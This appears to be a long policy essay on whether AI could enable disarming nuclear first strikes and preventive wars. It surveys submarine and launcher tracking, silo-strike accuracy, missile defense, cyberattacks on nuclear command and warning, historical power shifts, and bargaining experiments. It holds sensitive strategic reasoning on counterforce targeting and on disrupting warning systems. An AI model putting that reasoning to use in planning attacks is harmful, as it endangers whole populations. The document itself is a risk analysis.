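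Others are more worried. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that submarines might be unable to evade future detection. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of satellites, some using radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines and others using lasers that could detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. Pimpale assumes only AI that makes such equipment much cheaper to design, not superintelligence. If Sanchez is right, though, the satellites would contribute little even if they were cheap.

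Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim a network of sensors could cut enemy submarines' survival rate to 5 percent. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on what each submarine sounds like. Even if each submarine had only a 5 percent chance of surviving, an attacker facing ten would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one, and Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Horowitz (2026), in testimony about China's underwater drones and its Transparent Oceans program, called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

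A navy may not need to search the whole ocean to find missile submarines. During the Cold War, the American navy studied Soviet patrol routes, put sensors at narrow passages and practiced following submarines as they came through. Press writes that the navy was at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine and that the Soviet Union often didn't know how it stood in this contest. Winter-Levy agrees that America was good at tracking Soviet submarines but says it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. On either account, a country's safest weapons could become vulnerable without its noticing.

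Russia and China now respond to this danger by keeping their missile submarines in protected waters near home, which naval analysts call bastions. Mines, aircraft and attack submarines can threaten any force that enters to hunt the missile submarines. Stefanick expects new technology to help the defenders more than the hunters, because sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain close to home. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. Its number in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

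### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. If a launcher drives at 50 kilometers an hour and a weapon arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 25 kilometers, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometers. If the weapon arrives after 10 minutes, the area is only about 220 square kilometers. (Launchers that have to stay on roads have fewer places to go.)

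AI can save an attacker minutes in finding launchers. Winter-Levy considers this a natural use for AI because American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine, and parades in Beijing have provided many pictures that could be used to train software to recognize launchers. In most unclassified studies, the attacker then uses nuclear explosions to cover the area where a launcher could still be. Conventional weapons would have to hit much closer to each launcher, so the attacker would need missiles that can receive new target positions in flight or drones that can search the area themselves. Better recognition software would help with both.

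But the countermeasures are cheap. By the same arithmetic, a launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles and nets over roads, which increase the number of targets and make the attacker less sure about each one. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers unobserved. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI.

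In peacetime, however, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The obvious remedy is to send the launchers out more often, but in a crisis a rival might take that as preparation for an attack.

### Non-nuclear strikes on silos

Silos don't move, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them, but its weapons must land close enough to destroy them. Press calculates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now, because the missile's typical miss has fallen from 183 meters to about 120. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a single warhead's chance rose from 54 to 80 percent. Greater accuracy also makes it practical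 to aim three warheads at one silo, because the first explosion is less likely to ruin the others. Three would succeed 99 percent of the time.

Press's calculation assumes nuclear warheads, but Press expects attackers to be able to use mostly conventional weapons in the near future. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so an attacker that halves its typical miss distance can use a warhead one eighth as powerful. Half a ton of conventional explosive has about one 670,000th of the power of the warhead in Press's calculation. If the rule held across such a large difference in power, the conventional weapon would have to land about 88 times closer to its target, or within a meter and a half. Guided bombs can approach this accuracy in good conditions, and a weapon built to penetrate concrete might not need to be quite so accurate.

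AI could guide conventional weapons to missile silos by matching camera images with stored ones, which would help where the defender jams satellite navigation. It could also help plan strikes in which hundreds of missiles arrive at once. But the weapons would have to get through air defenses deep inside Russia or China, and a cruise missile might fly for hours, while the defender could launch its silo-based missiles within minutes. The defender could also build more silos than it has missiles and move the missiles among them.

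Conventional counterforce creates a problem for arms control even if it works imperfectly. When only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, a treaty that cut both arsenals equally removed the weapons needed for an attack along with the targets. If conventional missiles can also destroy silos, the same treaty removes targets but leaves many of the weapons that threaten the remaining ones. Press concludes that two small, equal arsenals might now both be vulnerable.

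### Missile defense

A country that can't destroy every enemy missile on the ground might try to shoot down the rest. It would have less than half an hour to detect them, predict their paths and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage only eleven, and there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one got through.

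AI could help missile defenses predict trajectories faster and distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn the difference from data the enemy controls, and Winter-Levy suggests that a country could alter its missile tests to mislead the software. He also says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

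Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending always costs more than attacking. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defending would cost less. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but the same article forecasts only about a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the costs equal. Attackers could then make defense far more expensive again by putting ten convincing decoys on each missile.

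Even the tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts is doubtful. He bases it partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research and overheads are roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale points to navigation instruments that sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, so suppliers may also be able to cut prices. The automated factories already discussed would make the forecast much more plausible. In his longer article, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

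Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon suggests that a country facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hide them near its ports. He sees no way for AI to rule this out reliably. But restoring deterrence this way would be dangerous, since a government could easily lose control of a hidden bomb.

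### Interference with command and warning

An attacker might block the order to use nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including radars, satellites, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy sees the most uncertainty, and the most plausible role for AI, in cyberattacks. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. He doesn't expect an attacker to take over a warning system completely, but thinks an attack could confuse or delay operators. A delay of a few minutes could matter a great deal, because he estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

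Governments can make cyberattacks harder by disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks. Fearon adds that crews could check orders against printed tables of random codes, which no hacker could read. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. The effects of a successful cyberattack would also wear off, so other forces would have to destroy the weapons before the victim recovered. The attacker could rehearse only against a model of the victim's network, built from what its spies had learned.

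Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

### How many weapons would survive

Many of these methods could make individual weapons more vulnerable, but an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. If a country has 100 launchers and each has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, five survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

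| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 percent, independently | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent, independently | 1 | 37 percent |
| 100 | 99.9 percent, independently | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 20 | 95 percent, independently | 1 | 36 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent nine times in ten, 59 percent otherwise | 5 | 33 percent |
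| 100 | All destroyed 95 percent of the time, none otherwise | 5 | 95 percent |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each of 100 launchers rises from 95 to 99 percent, the average number of survivors falls from five to one, but at least one launcher still survives 63 percent of the time. Small arsenals are much more exposed, so better sensors threaten North Korea more than Russia. Press argues that further cuts in nuclear weapons could make countries less safe.

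The last two rows show why it matters whether failures happen together. A jammed satellite network or a decoy that fools the recognition software could save many launchers at once. If the attack either works perfectly or fails completely, the average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker destroys all 100 launchers 95 percent of the time and faces retaliation from all 100 the other 5 percent. Treating launchers as independent can therefore make a deterrent look much safer than it is. It also understates how much retaliation the attacker could face.

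Combining different kinds of weapons protects against a failure that affects every weapon of one kind. If the attacker has a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten submarines, its chance of doing both is 22 percent, provided the two are independent. Press recommends such a mixture for this reason. Missile defense helps the attacker. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and a shield stops 90 percent of the warheads, the chance that nothing gets through in the first row of the table rises from 0.6 to 61 percent.

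The attacker also wouldn't know which row described its own situation. It could test a missile or a tracking algorithm, but not a simultaneous attack on an entire arsenal. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported complete certainty about the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would probably doubt it, and even if he believed it, attacking would mean risking American cities on an operation nobody had tried.

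### Which side adapts faster

Whether AI endangers a deterrent depends largely on how quickly the defender responds. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a usable military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. If the country adapts more slowly, it is vulnerable for a period. Pimpale guesses that a country with a large enough lead could become capable of a successful first strike in two to five years.

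Rivals would see an attacker deploying thousands of new satellites or interceptors, and they could start building decoys and tunnels well before the system was complete. They would find it much harder to notice better software for analyzing data the attacker already collects, though the attacker would still need time to integrate that software into its plans.

On this evidence, AI short of superintelligence probably won't enable a reliable disarming strike against the United States or Russia. The danger to smaller arsenals is more serious. A country with fully automated industry might eventually afford the sensors and interceptors that now cost too much, but its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it before it finished building them.

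### How fear could cause a nuclear war

A country may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if no rival could carry one out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries take when they bring AI into nuclear forces. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage warns that a government may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its deterrent is about to become useless.

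Even the defensive responses carry risks. If a country builds more warheads, its rival may think it wants to strike first, and may respond by building more of its own. If it sends launchers out onto the roads and has them drive faster, accidents become more likely. If it authorizes junior commanders to launch in case headquarters is destroyed, more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

Launching on warning is probably the most dangerous response, since it means firing before an enemy weapon has landed. It protects silos from a first strike, but warning systems have produced several false alarms, and leaders would have only minutes to recognize another. Under that pressure, governments might want AI to interpret the warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but insufficient, because nuclear-armed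 states haven't agreed on what the phrase means or how to enforce such a requirement. A person who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have little real control over the decision.

Press thinks countries can avoid launch on warning and large increases in their arsenals by combining mobile weapons with hardened ones. This is good advice for rich countries, but a small nuclear state may not be able to afford enough variety. Defense Priorities reports the view that such states have an incentive to use their weapons early and on a large scale, before they lose them.

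Conventional fighting could also destroy nuclear weapons by accident. In a war over Taiwan, American submarines would probably hunt Chinese attack submarines, some of them in the waters where China's missile submarines patrol. Stefanick cites advice that American leaders might have to limit such operations, and accept some loss of conventional advantage, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. Large numbers of autonomous underwater drones would make accidental attacks on missile submarines more likely if the drones couldn't reliably distinguish them from attack submarines. On land, some of China's mobile missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an attack on conventionally armed missiles may look like an attack on nuclear ones. Beijing wouldn't know whether its losses were accidental, and each one would make it more worried about its remaining weapons.

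Conventional weapons have already been used to attack a great power's nuclear forces. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed strategic bombers at their airfields in Operation Spider's Web. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its nuclear forces could provoke a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike, so Russia had less to fear than it would from the same attack by the United States.

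### Whether a small chance of retaliation is enough

Many scholars think these dangers are exaggerated because even a vulnerable arsenal will deter. They argue that no sane leader would accept a modest chance of losing several cities in return for anything a first strike could achieve. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Fearon similarly thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, even if AI made one more likely to succeed.

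More pessimistic scholars reply that deterrence has to work in the worst circumstances, against a desperate or enraged leader. Governments seem to hold their own forces to this standard. Press notes that nearly every nuclear-armed country has tried to make its retaliation certain. China was an exception for years, but it has begun to build a more secure arsenal as it has grown more powerful. American policy has also long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

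Both sides may be right, but about different situations. Suppose that a country would lose two cities if it struck first and twenty if it waited and its enemy struck first. In peacetime, when an enemy attack is very unlikely, striking first would sacrifice two cities to prevent an attack that probably wasn't coming. In a crisis, striking first would reduce the country's expected losses once the chance of an enemy attack exceeded 10 percent. If the enemy's forces were so secure that the country would lose eighteen cities even by striking first, that chance would have to exceed 90 percent. Better tracking and missile defense could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous without making a peacetime attack attractive. The enemy can do the same calculation and may fear a first strike more, giving it a reason to launch sooner.

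## The historical record of rapid shifts in economic and military power

Governments that expected a rival to overtake them have sometimes attacked it and sometimes made concessions. Political scientists have looked for patterns in these decisions, mostly using data on wars since 1815.

### What the statistical studies find

It is hard to tell which wars were preventive because almost every attacker claims to be defending itself. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted a war as preventive or preemptive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. Of the 79 interstate wars with more than 1,000 battle casualties between 1816 and 1997, between 19 and 33 percent met this definition, depending on its details. His best estimate was 29 percent, or about 23 wars.

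The rule cannot separate fear of an imminent attack from fear of long-term decline. It also leaves out states that both feared decline and wanted to change the existing order, as Germany arguably did in 1914. Because Lindley studied only wars, his figures don't show how many shifts in power passed peacefully.

Lindley also found that the states that started these preventive or preemptive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked. He takes this as a sign of desperation. The finding fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which a strong state facing decline has more reason to attack than a weak one. But his measure of power is crude. It combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, and leaves out weapon quality. A country that automated its factories could become much stronger with no change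 in the two population figures.

Preventive war depends on how powerful leaders expect a rival to become, which is harder to measure than its current power. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This is probably the most direct statistical support for the theory, although forecasts from historical data may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

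Even a large proportional increase in risk can leave war unlikely in any given year. If two rivals have a 1 in 200 chance of going to war each year, doubling that risk still leaves a 99 percent chance of peace in a given year. Over twenty years, though, the doubling raises the chance of war from about 10 percent to about 18 percent.

Higher interest on government debt also seems to make war between great powers more likely. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds this by extending an earlier study of great-power pairs between 1816 and 1992. One plausible reason is that a rising state with cheap credit can borrow against its future wealth to compensate its rival today. The article also presents a model in which improbable but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Explosive growth from AI could be such a shift, but the article uses historical data to test only the result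 about debt.

A nuclear weapons program can change the balance of power within a few years, much faster than ordinary economic growth. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country building the program was highly autocratic.

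The estimated effect of past violence is large but imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps reported a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.9 to 4.8. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation deterred these states. But Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. The two findings are compatible if fear of such consequences stops governments from carrying out attacks but not from planning them. A data set that combines plans with attacks would hide this difference.

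Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. The few peacetime attacks were in Iraq and Syria, which were much weaker than their attackers. His count predates the American strikes on Iran's nuclear program in 2025. No great power has attacked another's nuclear program in peacetime.

### Allison's sixteen cases

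The best-known count of power shifts, from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015). It lists 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The name refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta.

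If war and peace were equally likely, the chance of 12 or more wars in 16 cases would be only about 4 percent. So the count looks like evidence that such rivalries usually end in war, provided the cases are a fair sample.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that Allison doesn't define a rising power precisely enough to tell whether a country would count if it closed a fifth of an economic gap in 10 years, or in 50. Allison also selects countries that were already rivals, which Hanania compares to picking the most aggressive people in a bar to predict whether any two strong people will fight. A country that grew quickly without challenging anyone, as Japan did after the Second World War, would not enter the sample.

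The result also depends on which cases Allison includes. His project lists 14 more that it might add, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them would make the total 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, there would be about a 10 percent chance of at least that many wars, so most social scientists would not consider the result statistically significant.

Graduate students and faculty at New York University tried to replicate the project. They also found no formal measure of "rising" or "ruling" powers, and criticized its reliance on *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between historians. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page, the project's measures of national power are still being assembled. Allison accepts that the data set is too small for statistical claims and says he only wanted to explore a phenomenon. But in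 an article Hanania quotes, Allison judged from the same record that war between the United States and China was more likely than not.

The count also combines wars with different causes. In 1904 Japan, the rising power, attacked Russia after failing to negotiate a Russian withdrawal from Manchuria. In 1870 France, the established power, declared war on Prussia. French leaders expected to win and wanted to fight before Prussia grew stronger, although the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck had deliberately provoked them. France lost, and Germany united under Prussian leadership, the outcome France had hoped to prevent. Of these two attacks, only the French one fits the theory of preventive war, so the count of 12 wars doesn't measure how often declining powers attack.

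### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Before the First World War, German leaders feared they would soon be unable to defeat Russia. Russia had recovered from its loss to Japan and from revolutionary unrest, and in 1913 it announced a program to enlarge its army. According to the Belfer Center, Russian troops were expected to outnumber Germany's three to one by 1917.

Russia's railways were a more specific threat. Germany planned to defeat France quickly and then turn east, assuming Russia would need six weeks to mobilize. French investment in Russian railways was cutting this to two weeks. Germany could see that within a few years it would face a much larger enemy and its own war plan would no longer work.

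Many German leaders feared Russia's growth and wanted a preventive war while they still had a chance of winning. When Austria-Hungary, Germany's only reliable ally, confronted Serbia in the summer of 1914, Germany promised its support despite the risk of war with Russia. German leaders also feared that Austria-Hungary would collapse, and historians still disagree about how much responsibility Germany bears for the war. But the fear of Russia's growth seems to have made those leaders much more willing to risk it.

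In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy proposes that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, and how likely it thinks a later war is. German leaders expected their country to fall far behind quickly, and many thought a European war was bound to come eventually. A leader who expects war anyway has much less to lose by fighting now.

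Japan's attack on the United States is harder to explain this way because Japan was rising. Monteiro and Debs report that its economy grew from 15 percent of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. But Japan had few resources of its own and bought much of its oil from the United States. On July 24, 1941, it began advancing into Southeast Asia to secure supplies, and the next day the United States stopped selling it oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later.

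The shift was therefore sudden, and Japan could see it, since its planners could calculate how long their fuel would last. Monteiro and Debs explain the decision with a model in which a stronger state controls supplies that a weaker one needs. The stronger state can't commit to not exploiting this control, so the weaker one expects to keep only a share of its output equal to its chance of winning a war.

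For example, suppose the weaker state can invest an amount I to produce output worth A√I. If it could keep everything, it would invest (A/2)² and gain A²/4 after costs. If it can keep only a share p, equal to its chance of winning a war, it invests p² times as much, and a fraction (1 − p)² of the possible gain is lost. With a 30 percent chance of winning, it invests 9 percent of the efficient amount, and 49 percent of the possible gain is lost. War becomes rational in the model when the growth lost under peace is worth more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

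This gives weak states more reason to fight than they have in the usual bargaining model. They are less likely to win, but they lose more from a peace in which someone else controls their supplies.

But Japan's own aggression helped provoke the oil embargo. Japan had been fighting a large war in China since 1937, and American leaders worried that it would join Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. Monteiro and Debs don't claim that economics was the only cause of Japan's war with the United States, and other scholars blame Japanese overconfidence.

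France in 1870, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 all went to war partly to avoid a worse future, and all three lost. Leaders may misjudge their chances of winning as well as the decline they are trying to prevent. Lindley found that states that started wars won 73 percent of them in the nineteenth century but 33 percent after 1945.

### Rivals that did not attack

America overtook Britain without a war, although some British leaders thought one was possible. The American economy passed Britain's in size in the early 1870s and that of the entire British Empire by 1916. The shift took decades and was easy to see. Naval power shifted faster, as American tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, growing about 11 percent a year.

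In 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that a future war with America had become "something more than a possibility". Britain still had a much larger navy, but it had more dangerous rivals closer to home and no potential ally in the Americas. Its naval leaders quietly stopped counting the American fleet when deciding how many battleships Britain needed. By the end of 1903 Britain had given way to the United States throughout the Western Hemisphere, including over control of the future Panama Canal.

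Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have kept the United States weak. This is close to the reasoning behind preventive war, but by then he thought it was too late. Britain could also tolerate the concessions because they reduced its influence only in places far from home, whereas Germany in 1914 expected to become unable to defend itself against an army on its own border.

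The United States had a much greater military advantage to lose in the late 1940s. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, several years before American intelligence had expected. If the prospect of losing a large advantage were enough to cause war, we would expect the United States to have attacked before the Soviet test. According to Fuhrmann, some influential Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, but no president ordered them.

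One likely reason the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons is that its few early atomic bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. A preventive war would have been long and destructive. The Soviet Union didn't attack either, and worked to build its own bomb instead. This suggests that a great power can tolerate a rival's monopoly on a new weapon if it expects to catch up. But the American monopoly began at the end of an exhausting world war, when neither country was eager for another, so leaders might react differently to an AI lead that opened in peacetime.

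The United States faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his government considered attacking China's nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. The United States knew about the program well before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided not to strike. During a border crisis in 1969, Soviet leaders also considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities and decided against it.

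After its test, China still had far fewer weapons than either superpower and needed years to build forces that could reliably retaliate, so the balance of power did not suddenly reverse. China was gaining the ability to resist American threats but not to conquer the United States. That made it easier for the United States to show restraint than if China had been about to overtake it in every respect.

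China's economic growth since 1990 has come closer to doing that. At market exchange rates, its economy grew from about 6 percent of the size of America's in 1990 to about three quarters in 2021, after which the ratio fell somewhat. This growth was visible in published statistics, and much of it came from trade with the United States and its allies. China also expanded its armed forces, but the United States has not attacked. When an attack on Iran was still a proposal, Political Violence at a Glance described a preventive war over China's economic rise as less pressing than that attack but more serious.

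### Comparing the speed of the shifts

The table shows the rising side's share of the two sides' combined total. Comparing these shares with the earlier calculations again requires the crude assumption that a country's chance of winning a war equals its share. The figures for German manufacturing and rearmament come from the Belfer Center, and those for Japan come from Monteiro and Debs. The last two rows are hypothetical.

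| Rising side and its rival | Measure | Change in share | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Britain, 1860–1913 | Manufacturing output | 19 to 52 percent | 0.6 points |
| Japan and the United States, 1929–1940 | GDP | 13 to 19 percent | 0.5 points |
| China and the United States, 1990–2021 | GDP | 6 to 43 percent | 1.2 points |
| Germany and Britain with France, 1933–1937 | Defense spending | 33 to 67 percent | 8 points |
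| Equal economies growing at 15 and 3 percent, over five years | GDP | 50 to 63 percent | 2.7 points |
| Equal economies growing at 30 and 3 percent, over five years | GDP | 50 to 76 percent | 5.2 points |

In the earlier example of the bargaining model, a rising state could keep the peace with concessions if its rival's odds fell by less than about eight points a year, or about two points if the rival cared more about the future. Every historical economic shift in the table was slower than two points a year. The model therefore doesn't predict a preventive war in these cases, and the years of peace during these shifts are weak evidence that countries would tolerate explosive growth. At 30 percent growth, the balance would shift more than four times as fast as it did during China's rise.

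German rearmament is the only case in the table that moved that fast, and it contradicts the simple prediction. Britain and France together spent twice as much on defense as Germany in 1933, but by 1937 Germany spent twice as much as the two combined. Its aircraft production rose from 368 planes in 1933 to 5,235 in 1938, an average increase of about 70 percent a year. Yet Britain and France did not attack to stop the buildup, and declared war only in 1939, after Germany invaded Poland.

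Britain and France held back as Germany rearmed in the 1930s partly because they misread German aims. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought for years that Hitler only wanted to undo unfair terms imposed after the First World War. So a very fast shift in military power doesn't automatically cause preventive war, even when it is widely known. But waiting had terrible consequences, and a government that remembers them may be less patient with the next rival that arms quickly.

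### Has economic growth alone led to an attack?

None of these cases shows a great power attacking another just because its economy was growing. Britain and Germany before 1914 are a good test because the economic shift was so large. Germany produced half as much steel as Britain before 1870 and twice as much by 1914. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain became alarmed and moved closer to France and Russia. It went to war over Germany's threat to crush France and dominate the continent, not over steel.

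Earlier commercial rivalries fit the same pattern. England challenged the Dutch Republic's control of world trade in the seventeenth century, but it also expanded its fleet from 39 major ships to 80 in the two years before their first war. Prussia's industry and military victories both alarmed France, and in 1914 Germany worried most about Russia's soldiers and railways.

This is moderately reassuring, but it doesn't show that economic competition is harmless, because growth pays for the armies and fleets that rivals fear. In 1901 the head of the British Admiralty observed that the United States could build a larger navy than Britain's "if the Americans choose to pay for what they can easily afford". Britain had reason to be cautious before America built most of those ships. An automated economy could turn money into weapons faster, leaving a rival less time to see whether the leading country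 was choosing to arm.

Fear of a rival's economic growth can also lead a state to impose an embargo, which can lead to war. In Monteiro and Debs's model, the stronger state restricts supplies because it expects a richer rival to become a military threat. The export controls on advanced chips in the 2020s make this mechanism relevant to AI, although losing access to chips is much less urgent than running out of oil during a war.

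The lack of wars over growth alone may also reflect how rarely economic power has shifted quickly. Monteiro and Debs describe large, rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare", and no great power has grown at 30 percent a year. China's economy grew by about 14 percent in 2007, its fastest year this century, when it was still much smaller than America's. Some states may also have decided not to build weapons because they expected a preventive attack if they did. The record of shifts would omit these cases and so make rivals look more tolerant than they were.

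Nuclear weapons also complicate the historical comparison. Hanania calculates that, with Allison's proposed additions, only one of seven cases since the mid-twentieth century ended in war. If these were a random sample of similar cases, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to nearly 60 percent. Hanania also points out that much besides weapons has changed, including wealth, communications and the ability to watch rivals by satellite. All of these changes may have contributed to the lower rate.

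The attacks of 1870, 1914 and 1941 all took place before any country had nuclear weapons. Since then, the largest economic shift between great powers has been China's rise, which was much slower than the AI-driven growth that some economists think possible. The record therefore includes no case in which a nuclear-armed great power faced a rival whose economy was doubling every three years.

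## Laboratory experiments, wargames and simulations

The historical cases can't show whether fear of a power shift caused a war or only accompanied it. As Abbink observes in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, no two wars differ in just one respect, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single cause. An experimenter can stage the same dispute hundreds of times and change only one thing. The drawback is that the players are usually students competing for a few dollars.

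### Bargaining while power shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), 72 paid students played a game that closely follows Fearon's model of preventive war. Two players divide $1 in each period. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each player 20 cents. A computer then randomly picks a winner, who takes the whole dollar in that period and every later one. The declining player has a 70 percent chance of winning in the first period but only a 30 percent chance after that. After each period, the computer randomly decides whether the game continues.

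Tingley varied only the chance of continuing, which was 70 percent for half the students and 30 percent for the rest. The longer the game is likely to last, the more the declining player loses by becoming weaker. With a 70 percent chance of continuing, fighting at once is worth $2.13 on average, while accepting is worth only $1.56 even if the rising player gives away the entire first dollar, so the declining player should always fight. With a 30 percent chance, fighting is worth only 80 cents, and an offer of 73 cents in the first period is enough to prevent it.

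Each student played two sets of games, facing 11 opponents in turn in each set. In the second set, declining players fought in the first period 63 percent of the time when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. If the length of the future made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would appear about 8 percent of the time.

Many of the fights that theory did not predict happened because rising players offered too little. With a short future, they offered 63 cents on average, ten cents below what they should have, so declining players were often right to refuse. When Tingley looked only at offers of 70 cents or more, the gap widened to 61 percent versus 35 percent.

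In the first set of games the two groups barely differed (54 and 55 percent), which suggests that players had to learn how much the future mattered. Tingley also ran the long-future game with students from a game theory course. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games were about 9 percentage points more likely to fight, although the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more. He suggests that people with experience of shifting power might follow the model more closely than students do. But a government watching a rival automate its economy would face that situation only once, with no chance to practice.

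The odds shifted in every group in Tingley's experiment, so it tests the effect of a longer future more than the effect of the shift. *Preventive Wars* (2022) varied the shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang recruited 230 people through Nanjing Audit University for three versions of a two-stage game, which each person played 20 times with changing partners. In each stage, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player fights in either stage, any earlier deal is void, and the two players each pay 5 tokens to compete for all 20.

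In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting early is worth 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to give anything in the second, so the declining player should fight early. In another version, the declining player's chance of winning starts at 70 percent. Fighting early is then worth only 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a fight.

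Declining players fought in the first stage in 56.6 percent of games in the main version and 41 percent in the version with the smaller shift. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the figures were 46.8 and 25.1 percent. This is decent evidence that larger shifts cause more fighting, but it is imperfect because the declining player also starts out weaker in the version with the smaller shift.

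A third version tests the commitment problem more directly. The odds are the same as in the main version, but the rising player announces an offer for the second stage and the computer enforces it. Fighting fell from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. It might have fallen further if rising players had promised more, but in 42 percent of games they offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, too little to match the value of fighting.

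| Experiment | Declining player's chance of winning | Should fight, in theory | Did fight in the first stage |
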